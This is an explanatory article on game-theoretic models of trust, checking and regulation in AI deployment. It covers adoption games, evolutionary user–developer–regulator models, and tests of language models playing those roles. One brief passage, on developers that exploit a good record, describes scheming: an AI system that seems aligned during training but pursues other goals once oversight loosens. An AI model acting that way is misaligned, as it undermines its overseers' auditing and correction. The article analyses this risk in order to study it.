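# Game-theoretic models of trust and risk in AI deployment

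## Games, payoffs and common knowledge

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The parties are called players, and a game specifies who they are, what each can do, what each knows when it acts, and how much each likes the possible outcomes. Antoine Cournot analysed competition between two firms along these lines in 1838, and a 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made the subject a field of its own.

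Game-theoretic models of AI deployment mostly deal with three relationships between parties with interests of their own: user and AI system, auditor and audited party, and defender and attacker. The first is usually modelled as a relationship between the user and the developer, because the developer decides how much to spend on safety. In the second, the auditor spends money on checking, and the audited party saves money by breaking the rules. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the third with fraud detection, where fraudsters learn that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to several small ones. An unchanged detector that did well on last year's data can then do badly on this year's.

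### The adoption game

In a simple example, a user can adopt or decline an AI service, and its developer can be careful or careless in running it. Being careful might mean testing every update before release, and it costs the developer money. The user decides first and finds out only afterwards whether the developer was careful. The table shows the payoffs for each combination of choices, with the user's payoff first.

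| | Developer careful | Developer careless |
|---|---|---|
| User adopts | 4, 2 | −3, 3 |
| User declines | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

These numbers are payoffs, which measure how good an outcome is for each player. They can reflect anything the player cares about, such as money or embarrassment. Each player's scale is arbitrary, like a thermometer's, so the user's 4 can't be compared with the developer's 2.

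Backward induction solves the game by starting with the last move. Once the user has adopted, the developer gets 2 from care and 3 from carelessness, so it will be careless. The user can predict this, so she expects −3 from adopting and 0 from declining, and she declines. Both players end up with 0, although both would have preferred (4, 2).

Improving the service would not persuade the user to adopt it. Even if the user's payoff rose from 4 to 40, the developer would still prefer the 3 from carelessness to the 2 from care, so the user would still decline. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, similarly show that a customer's gain from high-quality internet service is irrelevant until the provider has a reason to supply it. If a regulator fines carelessness and the fine costs the developer 2, carelessness yields 3 − 2 = 1 while care still yields 2, so the developer is careful and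 the user adopts. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect, and in the model the developer never has to pay it. The threshold of 1 assumes that the regulator always detects carelessness. If it catches only one careless developer in four, the fine has to exceed 4.

A strategy specifies what a player would do in every possible situation, including those that never arise. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Without the fine, "decline" for the user and "careless if adopted" for the developer form an equilibrium. "Adopt" and "careful" do not, because the developer could gain 1 by switching to "careless".

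A game can have more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium need not be good for anybody. If the fine stays in place but the developer has to settle its practices before it learns whether the user will adopt, "adopt" and "careful" form an equilibrium, but so do "decline" and "careless". A developer with no users loses nothing by being careless, and a user who faces a careless developer does better to decline. Turocy and von Stengel find a similar pair of equilibria when they add an opt-out clause to the internet provider's contract, and they observe that players sometimes get stuck at the worse one. A fine that is large enough in theory may therefore fail to change a market in which users expect carelessness and developers expect users to decline.

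Players can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which picks each action with a set probability. Some games have no equilibrium without one. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who expects it, and the only equilibrium has both players choosing each action a third of the time. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. In the adoption game, a developer that tests only some of its updates plays a mixed strategy. If it is careless with probability *p*, the user's expected payoff from adopting is 4(1 − *p*) − 3*p*, or 4 − 7*p*. This is positive when *p* is below 4/7, so the user will adopt even if the developer is careless half the time.

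### Moving first

In the adoption game, the user moves first and gains nothing from it. If the developer can move first instead, the result is a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it and responds. If the developer binds itself to taking care in a way the user can see, the user adopts and the developer receives a payoff of 2 instead of 0, without the need for a fine.

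The developer can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If it commits to being careless exactly half the time, the user expects 0.5 from adopting, which beats 0, so she adopts and the developer expects 2.5. As the probability of carelessness rises towards 4/7, the developer's payoff approaches 2 + 4/7, about 2.57, and the user's approaches 0. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) describes a small game with the same pattern, in which the leader gets 1 without commitment, 2 by committing to a single action, and 2.49 by committing to play one action 49% of the time and another 51%.

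The advantage of mixing depends on two conditions. First, the commitment must be binding. A developer that merely announces it will be careful would still gain by going back on its word, and a user who sees this ignores the announcement. Second, the follower must observe the probabilities but not the outcome of each draw. A user who could see which updates the developer had tested would adopt only those, and the advantage would disappear.

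A player who can commit first to a strategy, including a mixed one, never does worse than when both players choose at once. The follower may do worse. In Turocy and von Stengel's example, two chip makers earn $16 million each when they set output simultaneously. If one commits first, it earns $18 million and the other earns $9 million.

### Types and the common prior

So far the user has known the developer's payoffs. Suppose now that she is unsure of them. With probability *q* the developer gains from carelessness, as in the table. With probability 1 − *q* it does not, perhaps because it would lose other customers, and carelessness brings it only 1. The first kind of developer will be careless if the user adopts and the second kind careful, so her expected payoff from adopting is

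4(1 − *q*) − 3*q* = 4 − 7*q*.

Adoption has a positive expected payoff for the user only if *q* is below 4/7, or about 57%. At *q* = 0.5 she expects a payoff of 0.5 and adopts; at 0.6 she expects −0.2 and declines. The arithmetic is the same as for the mixed strategy, but no developer here is randomising. Each developer knows what it will do, and only the user is uncertain.

The analysis gets harder when the developer must consider the user's beliefs. Suppose the developer has to give up 1 to launch the service, before the user decides whether to adopt it. A developer that gains from carelessness earns 3 if the user adopts, so it launches if it thinks the chance of adoption is above a third. A developer that does not gain from carelessness earns 2, so it launches only if it thinks the chance is above a half. If both kinds estimate the chance at 40%, only the kind that gains from carelessness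 launches. A user who realises this should treat the launch as a warning. The developer should then revise its 40% estimate, the user should take that revision into account, and so on.

When two players do not know each other's payoffs, each needs an expectation about the other's payoffs, then one about the other's expectation, and so on without end. The economist John Harsanyi (1967) avoided this regress in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* by having chance draw a type for each player before play begins. A type consists of the private facts about a player, such as its payoffs or abilities, that others are unsure of. Each player learns only its own type, but all of them know the probabilities that governed the draw.

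The result is a Bayesian game, in which players have types, hold probabilities over one another's types, and choose strategies that specify an action for each type. In equilibrium, no type of any player gains by changing its action while the others keep theirs. When *q* is below 4/7, the adoption game without the launch cost has an equilibrium in which the user adopts, the developer type that gains from carelessness is careless, and the other type is careful.

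A player's type can include more than its preferences. Harsanyi shows that not knowing which actions an opponent has available is equivalent to not knowing its payoffs, since one can treat an unavailable action as an available one with a payoff so low that nobody would choose it. His types also include what a player believes about the others.

The device requires a common prior, which is one probability distribution over types that all players share and know they share. In the adoption game, the prior is the number *q*, the probability that the developer gains from carelessness. The user no longer has to know what the developer gains, but she and the developer must agree on *q*, and each must know that they agree. Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose beliefs are not consistent with a common prior, but most applied models use the more convenient version, which assumes one.

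### What common knowledge requires

A standard model assumes common knowledge, which requires more than each player knowing that they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes it from mutual knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge if every player knows it. It is common knowledge if all know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end. In symbols, let *K*¹(*A*) mean that everyone knows *A*, and let *K*ᵐ(*A*) mean that everyone knows *K*ᵐ⁻¹(*A*). Then *A* is common knowledge when *K*ᵐ(*A*) holds for every *m*.

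If every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, that fact is mutual knowledge, even if each student thinks she is the only one who knows. If somebody announces it to the class, it becomes common knowledge, though nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

The difference between a fact that everyone knows and one that is common knowledge can change what people do. Suppose two diners at a barbecue both have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so both know that at least one face is dirty. Neither wipes her face, because each thinks she may be clean. If she were, the other would not know that anyone was dirty. The cook then announces that at least one face is dirty and rings a bell repeatedly until the dirty diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each diner can now infer that her own face is dirty, because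 if it were clean, the other would have wiped hers at the first ring. Both diners wipe their faces at the second ring.

The adoption game without types requires little shared knowledge. To decline by backward reasoning, the user must know the developer's payoffs, know that the developer knows them too, and know that it will choose whatever gives it the highest payoff. The developer doesn't need to know anything about her. Longer games require more. In a four-move game that the encyclopedia analyses, the first player needs fourth-order knowledge, and each further move requires more. Modellers often assume common knowledge of the whole game, which is enough for games of any length but is a far stronger assumption than a two-move game needs.

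Ordinary communication fails to meet the literal definition of common knowledge. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) describe a message that takes either one or two seconds to arrive, sent at a time the receiver does not know. After two seconds the sender is sure that it has arrived. But the receiver may have only just got it and may think it was sent one second ago, so the sender cannot yet be sure that he knows she is sure. That takes another second, as does each further level of knowledge, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels. Gonczarowski and Moses solve this by defining common knowledge in terms of what the sender knows when she sends the message and what the receiver knows when he receives it, instead of what both know at the same moment. Under that definition, a delivered message can create common knowledge.

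This seems to me to justify assuming common knowledge of things like a published schedule of fines. But a player may have good reason to hide its payoffs, so Rios Insua and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic in security settings.

### Four meanings of trust

The word "trust" causes trouble of its own, because papers on AI deployment use it for four different kinds of behaviour.

If adoption counts as trust, as some hold, then the fine of 2 made the user trust the developer, even though her opinion of its character may not have changed. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier models of AI governance for equating the two. They argue that trust is one influence on adoption, and that a model that treats them as the same thing cannot show how trust affects adoption.

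Experiments often measure trust as an amount of money. In the Trust Game, the investment experiment of Berg and colleagues, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to give back. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, prefer this to questionnaires because the sender takes an actual risk, whereas people may report distrust of an AI system and rely on it anyway. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, object that sending money is already a cooperative act, so researchers cannot use the amount sent to determine whether trust causes cooperation.

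Delegation is a narrower decision than adoption, and users make it again with every task. Someone who adopted a coding agent months ago may still write the difficult functions herself. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can either do a task herself, with effort and certain success, or pay a smaller fee to an AI agent that may fail. In this Bayesian game, the agent's type consists of its honesty and its ability, and the user's starting probabilities for both are common knowledge.

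Perret and colleagues, and later Bashir and colleagues, measure trust as reduced checking, which means how much less often one party checks what another has done after the other has built a good record. Checking takes time and effort, and an outsider can observe how often a person or a language model does it without knowing anything about its inner states. A user who never checks because it takes too much time or effort shows no trust in this sense, since the reduction must follow a good record. A programmer who subscribes to a coding agent, hands it most of her work and reads every line it returns trusts it a great deal by the measures of adoption and delegation, but hardly at all by this one.

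## When a user can stop checking an AI system

The user in the adoption game declined because the developer had nothing to lose by being careless. But most users of an AI system come back to it, so a careless developer can lose future business. Suppose that after each use the user needs the service again with probability *w*, and that she adopts until she finds carelessness, then leaves for good. A careful developer earns 2 per use, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *w*). A careless one earns 3 once and then nothing. Care is the better choice when 2/(1 − *w*) > 3, or *w* > 1/3.

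This works only if nobody knows which use will be the last. If both sides knew that the user would leave after the tenth use, the developer would be careless on the tenth, since nothing follows it. The user would therefore decline the tenth, which would remove the developer's reason to be careful on the ninth, and so on back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the same argument for that game, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When the end is unknown and the future matters enough, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so can permanent defection or any frequency of mutual cooperation in between. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem.

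Theory therefore allows cooperation without predicting it. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled laboratory data on 2,415 people who played prisoner's dilemmas, most of them repeated. For one set of payoffs, they estimated how often people would cooperate in the opening round. Raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% raised cooperation from 49% to 62% among beginners, and from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth game. People learned to respond more to the chance of future rounds as they gained experience.

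### The price of checking

So far the user has learned without effort whether the developer was careful. With an AI system, finding this out often takes a lot of work, because somebody has to read the code, look up the references or compare the recommended product with its rivals. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) adds this work to a repeated prisoner's dilemma as a deduction from a player's payoff for each check. The best-known strategy for that game is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player using tit for tat has to check in every round to know which move to copy, so the deduction applies every time.

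In Han and colleagues' model, a trusting player starts with tit for tat. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set threshold, she always cooperates and checks the partner's moves only occasionally. In the baseline, cooperating takes 1 from a player's payoff and adds 2 to the partner's. The trusting strategy was the most common one when checking took between 0 and about 0.3 from the player's payoff, while tit for tat became rare as that amount rose.

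It makes sense to define trust as reduced checking because checks take money or effort. Trust saves some of that, and a model can compare the saving with the risk. If checks were free, trust would bring only risk. Some users skip checks without waiting for the system to build a good record. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes people who care most about how much they produce and judge output by how fluent and confident it sounds, while more cautious users settle into selective checks.

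### How successful strategies spread

Users usually decide how closely to read a chatbot's answers by trying something or doing what a colleague does. Evolutionary game theory suits this behaviour because it studies how strategies spread through a population when people copy the more successful ones. It does not require users to work out an equilibrium or reason about each other's reasoning.

The theory began in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces it to R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why many species have equal numbers of males and females even when most males never mate. When males are scarce, a male can expect more grandchildren than a female, and the reverse is true when females are scarce. The ratio therefore moves back towards equality. In this example, as in the wider theory, a strategy's success depends on how many others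 follow it. John Maynard Smith and George Price developed the idea into a general theory in the 1970s, and social scientists later applied it to habits and norms.

For a very large population, the standard tool is the replicator equation. If a share *x* of the population follows a strategy with payoff *f*, and the average payoff is *f̄*, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*).

A strategy that earns more than the average grows, and one that earns less shrinks. In a small population luck matters too, so modellers let one randomly chosen player A compare payoffs with another, B, and copy B's strategy with probability

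1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*f*_B − *f*_A))).

*β* measures how closely copying follows success. At *β* = 0.1, the value in most of the work discussed here, a player copies another player who earns 1 more than she does 52.5% of the time, so inferior strategies often spread by chance. At *β* = 5, she does so 99% of the time. Players also occasionally switch to a random strategy, which brings back strategies that have died out. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives a short proof that random imitation follows the replicator equation once chance averages out, so the two methods describe the same process at different scales.

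Copying a successful strategy can mislead users. A strategy such as never checking the AI system may earn a lot only because of what everyone else is doing, and its advantage can vanish once enough people adopt it.

### The repeated user-developer game

In the model of Han and colleagues, the two players have the same choices and the same payoffs. Bashir and colleagues replaced these players with separate populations of users and developers, whose members copy only others in the same population. A developer is either safe or unsafe, and earns a benefit in each round that a user adopts its system. A safe developer pays the cost of safety even if nobody adopts its system, while an unsafe developer pays a penalty in each round of adoption. The penalty is fixed, so no regulator in the model decides whether to enforce it.

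Users have five strategies:

- An *unconditional adopter* always adopts and never checks.
- A *non-adopter* never adopts.
- A *constant checker* plays tit for tat. She adopts in the first round, checks in every round, and adopts again only if the last check found the system safe.
- A *trusting checker* does the same until she has seen a set number of safe rounds in a row. She then adopts regardless and checks only with some probability, and goes back to constant checks if one of them finds unsafe behaviour.
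- A *distrusting checker* does the reverse. After a run of unsafe rounds she stops adopting and checks only occasionally to see whether the developer has improved.

A user's payoff from an unsafe system is the benefit she would get from a safe one, multiplied by a risk factor. At 0.5 she gets half that benefit, and at −1 the unsafe system harms her as much as a safe one would help her.

As an example, let the user's benefit and the developer's benefit both be 4, the cost of safety 1, the penalty 0.5 and the risk factor −1. The game lasts 10 rounds and each check costs 0.2. Trusting and distrusting checkers switch after 3 rounds and then check with probability 0.25. The table gives average payoffs per round, with the user's first.

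| User's strategy | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional adopter | 4, 3 | −4, 3.5 |
| Non-adopter | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Constant checker | 3.8, 3 | −0.6, 0.35 |
| Trusting checker | 3.905, 3 | −0.6, 0.35 |
| Distrusting checker | 3.8, 3 | −0.495, 0.35 |

The 3.905 comes from counting checks. A trusting checker who meets a safe developer checks 3 times, then an average of 0.25 × 7 = 1.75 more times. Those 4.75 checks reduce the checker's payoff by 0.95, or 0.095 per round. The 0.35 is the unsafe developer's payoff of 3.5 from its single round of adoption, averaged over ten rounds.

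A developer earns 3.5 by being unsafe and 3 by being safe when users never check. When users do check, being unsafe earns only 0.35, while being safe still earns 3. Checking therefore makes being safe more profitable than being unsafe, and safe developers spread. But once developers are safe, the unconditional adopter, who never checks, earns 4, compared with 3.905 for the trusting checker and 3.8 for the constant checker. Users copy whoever earns most, so checking declines and unsafe developers return.

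The table also shows how far checking can fall before that happens. If a share *m* of users check and the rest adopt unconditionally, an unsafe developer earns 3.5 − 3.15*m* on average, which is less than 3 as long as *m* is above about 16%. One user in six checking is therefore enough to deter unsafe development, and the other five benefit without checking. Each user who checks would earn slightly more by adopting unconditionally instead.

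When there are too few careful users and developers start to cut corners, checking becomes worthwhile again. Trusting checkers do better than unconditional adopters once about 3% of developers are unsafe. Nobody gains by switching strategy when 16% of users are trusting checkers and 97% of developers are safe, so this point is an equilibrium. Bashir and colleagues rule out an equilibrium with this mixture, although their payoff table yields one for these numbers. Under the replicator equation, the population circles the equilibrium without settling on it, and a large swing can end in collapse. If fewer than about 12% of developers are safe, every strategy that involves adopting has a negative average payoff, and users leave.

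### Three long-run outcomes

Bashir and colleagues found three simple states to which the two populations return after a small disturbance. The conditions for these states don't involve the cost of checking.

| Long-run outcome | Stable when |
|---|---|
| Users do not adopt and developers are unsafe | The risk factor is negative, whatever the penalty |
| Users adopt and developers are unsafe | The risk factor is positive and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
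| Users adopt and developers are safe | The penalty is above the cost of safety |

Users can keep adopting an unsafe system when it is worse than a safe one but better than none. In the example, with a risk factor of 0.5, a user who adopts an unsafe system unconditionally earns 2 per round. A user who always checks earns 0, because her only possible response to finding that the system is unsafe is to stop using it.

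Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1.5 ends the cycle. An unsafe developer then earns only 2.5 from users who never check, while a safe one earns 3, so developers do better by being safe even if no user checks. But with a risk factor of −1, the state in which nobody adopts the system also remains stable. The adoption game with a fine similarly kept its worse equilibrium when the developer had to choose its practices in advance.

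Whether the market gets out of that state depends on where it starts, and here checking matters even with the high penalty. If users either adopt unconditionally or not at all, adoption benefits them only if more than half of developers are safe, and safety benefits developers only if more than two thirds of users adopt. If the adopters check constantly instead, adoption benefits them once 14% of developers are safe, because a checker who meets an unsafe system loses one round instead of ten. Safety benefits developers once 27% of users adopt. Bashir and colleagues conclude that checking strategies don't change which outcomes are possible but strongly affect which one the population reaches. This reasoning suggests that a regulator introducing a penalty in a market users have already deserted should make checking easier at the same time.

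### What the simulations add

Stability conditions don't show how long a population takes to reach an outcome, or how much chance or experimentation can delay it. Bashir and colleagues therefore ran the model in three ways, with a milder risk factor of −0.2 and a safety cost of 0.5.

The first analysis used finite populations of 100 users and 100 developers, with the imitation rule given above. Without the trusting and distrusting strategies, the populations spent most of their time with unsafe developers and no adoption at a penalty of 0.1. At a penalty of 1, unconditional adoption dominated. Bashir and colleagues then added the two strategies, which cut back on checks. These strategies became the most common at checking costs below about 0.2, and they raised adoption at every cost tested, even where few users followed them.

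The second analysis used the replicator equation, with the penalty at 0.1. When the cost of checking was low, developers became safe and distrusting checkers became the largest group of users. At a cost of 0.5, both populations cycled repeatedly between safety and breakdown. At a cost of 1, users gave up checking, developers turned unsafe, and adoption collapsed. The good result at low cost is not fully secure, because once all developers are safe, users who never check do better than those who check at any positive cost.

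In the third analysis, each user and developer was a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error from its own payoffs instead of copying others. It keeps an estimate *Q* of what each strategy earns and, after each payoff *R*, changes it by *a*(*R* − *Q*), where *a* is the learning rate. It usually picks the strategy with the highest estimate and occasionally picks at random. With a learning rate of 0.05 and random choices 1% of the time, enough trusting checkers survived at a cost of 1 to keep developers building safe systems. At a cost of 2, half of what a safe system is worth to the user, safety and adoption disappeared.

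More experimentation kept more developers safe as the cost rose. When choices were random 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. Three of the five strategies involve checks, so random choice alone keeps about 6% of users checking at any moment, whether or not checking benefits them. Faster learning had the opposite effect. At a learning rate of 0.2, users stopped checking sooner, and every developer was unsafe once the cost reached 1.5.

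In all three analyses, a lower cost of checking favours the supply of safe AI systems. The cost at which safe supply breaks down can be 1 or above 2 for the same penalty, depending on how people are assumed to learn. Nobody has fitted these numbers to real users, so the thresholds shouldn't guide policy.

### Developers that exploit a good record

A developer in this model chooses once between safe and unsafe and keeps to its choice. Real developers release updates, so one that knows when its users stop checking could behave well until then and cut corners afterwards. Its good record would then give users no reason to trust it.

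Han and colleagues' earlier model included an exploiter that cooperates until it reaches its partner's trust threshold and then defects for good. Perret and colleagues tested this strategy in a wider range of games. Trusting players remained common despite it, and in the prisoner's dilemma the two strategies together raised cooperation at every checking cost tested. The test is fairly demanding because the exploiter knows exactly when its partner will check less. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for trust, since a real exploiter would have to spend resources to find out.

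Exploiters benefit from short relationships with high stakes and from too little checking after trust has formed. When Han and colleagues set the average relationship length at 20 rounds and multiplied the payoffs by 1,000, exploiters became by far the most common players and trusting players almost vanished. In longer relationships, trusting players did well even at high stakes. An intermediate rate of checking worked best, since frequent checks waste money and rare ones let an exploiter continue for many rounds. When checks cost little but trusting players seldom made them, the population cooperated less than it would have without any trusting or exploiting players.

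In the example above, whether a developer gains from exploiting trust depends on how often the user checks. Suppose a developer is safe for 3 rounds and unsafe for the other 7, and faces a trusting checker. It earns 3 in each of the first 3 rounds and 3.5 in each later round until she catches it. If she checks with probability 0.25, it can expect about 3.5 unsafe rounds before she leaves and an average of 2.11 over the ten rounds, compared with 3 for staying safe. If she checks with probability 0.04, it can expect 6.2 unsafe rounds and an average of 3.07, so exploitation earns more than staying safe. The two strategies earn the same when she checks with probability of about 0.05.

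Even frequent checks fail near the end of a game when the developer knows which round is last. A developer that is safe for nine rounds and unsafe in the tenth and last gains 0.5 against any adopter, for the same reason that cooperation unravelled at the start of this section. A company about to retire a product is in roughly this position.

Perret and colleagues see the same pattern in scheming, a behavior that worries AI safety researchers, in which an AI system appears to share its developer's goals during training but pursues others once oversight loosens. The checking cost is then the cost of auditing the system. They note that players in their model can't change their threshold or checking rate as they learn, and that a player who has lost trust never regains it. If trust could recover, cooperation might last longer, but an exploiter could also try again.

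### Checks that give the wrong answer

All three models assume that a check reveals the truth. Han and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote, on the condition that the player pays enough. By contrast, checks are right only 92% of the time in *PA-User* (2026), which simulates people reading a mixture of human and AI-written text. A user can accept an item, discard it, or pay to check where it came from.

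Suppose the constant checker in the example had checks of that quality. With a safe developer, she would get a false alarm in 8% of rounds and sit out the next one. Her average payoff would fall from 3.8 to 3.51, so the false alarms would reduce her payoff by more than the checks do. The developer would still have a strong reason to be safe, because its payoff would be 2.71 if it was safe and 0.60 if it was unsafe. If every user checked every round, a check that caught unsafe behaviour only one time in six and never raised a false alarm would be enough to make safety the developer's better choice. So errors are harmful mainly because they give users another reason to stop checking.

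That calculation treats each error as independent of the last. This assumption fails for a fault that ordinary checks can't detect, because every user who checks will miss it. The developer then earns as much from users who check as from those who don't, and its only incentive to be safe is the penalty it would face if someone else discovered the fault.

Occasional checks have an advantage when players make mistakes in their behaviour rather than in their checking. Perret and colleagues let players defect by accident. A single slip can set off long retaliation between two cooperating tit-for-tat players, whereas a trusting player often misses it and keeps cooperating. The trusting and exploiting strategies together still raised cooperation when players slipped in up to 10% of rounds, and in the prisoner's dilemma they helped most at error rates of 2% to 3%. Checking less can therefore keep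 a user from abandoning a sound AI system over an occasional failure.

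## Users, developers and regulators

In the repeated game of Bashir and colleagues, an unsafe developer automatically incurs a fixed penalty. In practice, someone has to spend money to investigate and punish the developer. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds a third population, regulators, who decide whether to do this work. A regulator could be a public body or a private audit firm to which a government has delegated enforcement, and either kind protects its own budget.

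### A regulator with nothing to gain

Each game has one user, one developer and one regulator. The user adopts the AI system or declines it, the developer makes it safe or unsafe, and the regulator enforces the rules or is lax. Trust in this model means the user's single decision to adopt. Within each population, players copy those who do better, as in the evolutionary models described earlier.

In the simulations, a safe system is worth 4 to a user who adopts it. An unsafe one is worth 4 multiplied by the risk factor, as in the repeated game. The developer earns 4 if the user adopts and pays 0.5 to make the system safe. If the system is unsafe and the regulator enforces, the developer pays a penalty of 1.5. The regulator also receives 4 when the user adopts, which could come from a tax on AI sales. Enforcing costs the regulator 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer costs it another 0.5.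 The table shows the payoffs when the user adopts, with the developer's first.

| | Regulator enforces | Regulator is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Developer safe | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 4 |
| Developer unsafe | 2.5, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the user declines, a safe developer and an enforcing regulator each lose 0.5, and everyone else gets 0.

The regulator does better by being lax in every case. Let *x* be the share of users who adopt, *y* the share of developers who are safe and *z* the share of regulators who enforce. If enforcing costs *e* and punishing costs *v*, a regulator's average gain from enforcing is

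−*e* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*,

which is negative whatever the other players do. Enforcement therefore dies out. A developer's gain from being safe is *pxz* − *s*, where *p* is the penalty and *s* the cost of safety, so it falls to −*s* when nobody enforces. Developers become unsafe, and users adopt only if unsafe AI is still better than none.

A harsher penalty *p* doesn't give the regulator more incentive to enforce the rules, because *p* doesn't appear in its payoff. The regulator receives the same funding whether or not it enforces them. Alalawi and colleagues consider two ways to change that, and both remain in the journal version (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2026, *Applied Mathematics and Computation*).

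### Rewards for catching unsafe developers

The first remedy is a government reward *r* each time a regulator catches an unsafe developer whose system a user has adopted. The gain from enforcing becomes

*x*(1 − *y*)(*r* − *v*) − *e*.

When every user adopts and every developer is unsafe, this is positive if *r* exceeds *v* + *e*. The reward must therefore exceed 1 when enforcing costs 0.5, and 5.5 when it costs 5. The penalty must also exceed the cost of safety, or developers would ignore the regulator.

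Even then, developers don't stay safe, because once enforcement has made them safe, regulators have no one to catch and earn no reward. Regulators then become lax, and unsafe developers return. With the reward *r* at 2 and the other payoffs as above, regulators gain from enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers gain from being safe when more than a third of regulators enforce. The shares of safe developers and enforcing regulators cycle around these thresholds, and an average of two thirds of developers are safe over a full cycle. Raising the reward to 3.5 would increase that average to five sixths. Raising the penalty would leave it at two thirds and reduce the average share of regulators who enforce.

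The reward also works only if AI isn't too risky. In simulations with 100 players in each population, Alalawi and colleagues found that users came to adopt only when the risk factor was positive. If unsafe AI is harmful, a market with no users stays that way, as it did without regulators, and the first regulator to enforce gets no reward. In the equations for very large populations, the cycle can persist despite mild harm if enough users adopt at the start. One passage in the preprint lists full adoption of safe AI with lax regulators as a stable outcome when unsafe AI is harmful. The model's payoffs rule this out, since any developer could then save 0.5 by dropping safety.

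### Users who look at the regulator's record

The second remedy works through the users, who can see the regulator's record and adopt only if it enforces. A lax regulator then loses its funding, *g*, and the gain from enforcing is

*x*[*g* + (1 − *y*)(*r* − *v*)] − *e*.

If all users adopt on this condition and all developers are safe, a regulator gains *g* − *e* by enforcing, where *g* is its funding and *e* is the cost of enforcement. Safe AI with enforcement is therefore stable when funding exceeds the cost of enforcement and the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. This outcome is stable without a reward, even if unsafe AI is harmful. With funding of 4, a regulator gains 3.5 by enforcing if enforcement costs 0.5, but loses 1 if it costs 5. This is consistent with the simulations, in which conditional users brought about enforcement and safe AI at the lower cost for every reward tested,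 whether the risk factor was positive or negative.

Conditional users can also help a market leave the trap. While regulators are lax, a conditional user never adopts and earns 0, the same as a user who always declines, so conditional users can become common by chance. Once they are common, the first regulator to enforce gains funding, and the first developer to become safe avoids the penalty.

At an enforcement cost of 5, regulators have a reason to enforce only if the reward is above 1.5 and there are unsafe developers to catch. The cycle returns if unsafe AI has some value to users, but nobody adopts AI if unsafe AI is harmful. Conditional trust can even leave users worse off at this cost, because when unsafe AI is better than none, they turn down a system that would have benefited them if the regulator is lax.

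The remedy assumes that users learn the regulator's record accurately and without effort. Learning that record may be easier than checking the AI system, but few people know who examined the chatbot they use, if anyone did. Alalawi and colleagues recommend a register of models, so that users can match each evaluation to a system, and suggest that evaluators publish their planned tests in advance. They also recommend public investment in the capacity to assess large AI systems, to lower the cost of enforcement.

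### Language models in the three roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play this game. Three copies of the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played the user, developer and regulator. The prompt described the game in words, and the players could not communicate. Some games lasted one round and others lasted ten, which let players react to earlier rounds. The researchers varied the reward, and set the enforcement cost at 0.5 or 5 and the risk factor at −0.1 or 0.2. The table shows how often each role cooperated.

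| Game | Users adopted | Developers were safe | Regulators enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one round | Seldom | Sometimes | Often, and more with higher rewards |
| GPT-4o, one round, conditional trust | More often | More often | More often |
| Mistral Large, one round, enforcement cost 5 | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Mistral Large, one round, conditional trust | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom |
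| GPT-4o, ten rounds | Seldom, with little change | Often at first, then less | Often at first, then less |
| Mistral Large, ten rounds | Mostly, after an early dip | Mostly, after an early dip | Mostly, after an early dip |

Without conditional trust, the evolutionary model usually predicted that users would adopt unsafe AI under lax regulators. GPT-4o showed nearly the opposite pattern, in which regulators enforced the rules and users declined to adopt AI. Conditional trust made GPT-4o more cooperative at both enforcement costs, although the theory predicts this only at the lower cost. Conditional trust made Mistral Large uncooperative at both costs, which fits the theory only at the higher cost. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's behavior moved closer to the evolutionary prediction.

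Mistral Large's choices were furthest from those its payoffs favoured when enforcing took 5 from the regulator's payoff and trust was unconditional. A regulator facing a safe developer and a user who adopts then gets −1 from enforcing and 4 from being lax, yet Mistral Large mostly enforced, so it can't have been simply maximising the payoffs in its prompt.

Small changes to the prompt also affected the results. Buscemi and colleagues gave one player at a time a personality, such as a risk-averse user or a strict regulator, in the conditional game with an enforcement cost of 0.5 and a risk factor of −0.1. In most of these games, the most frequent result was an unsafe developer, a lax regulator and a user who declined. GPT-4o had been far more cooperative in the same game without personalities.

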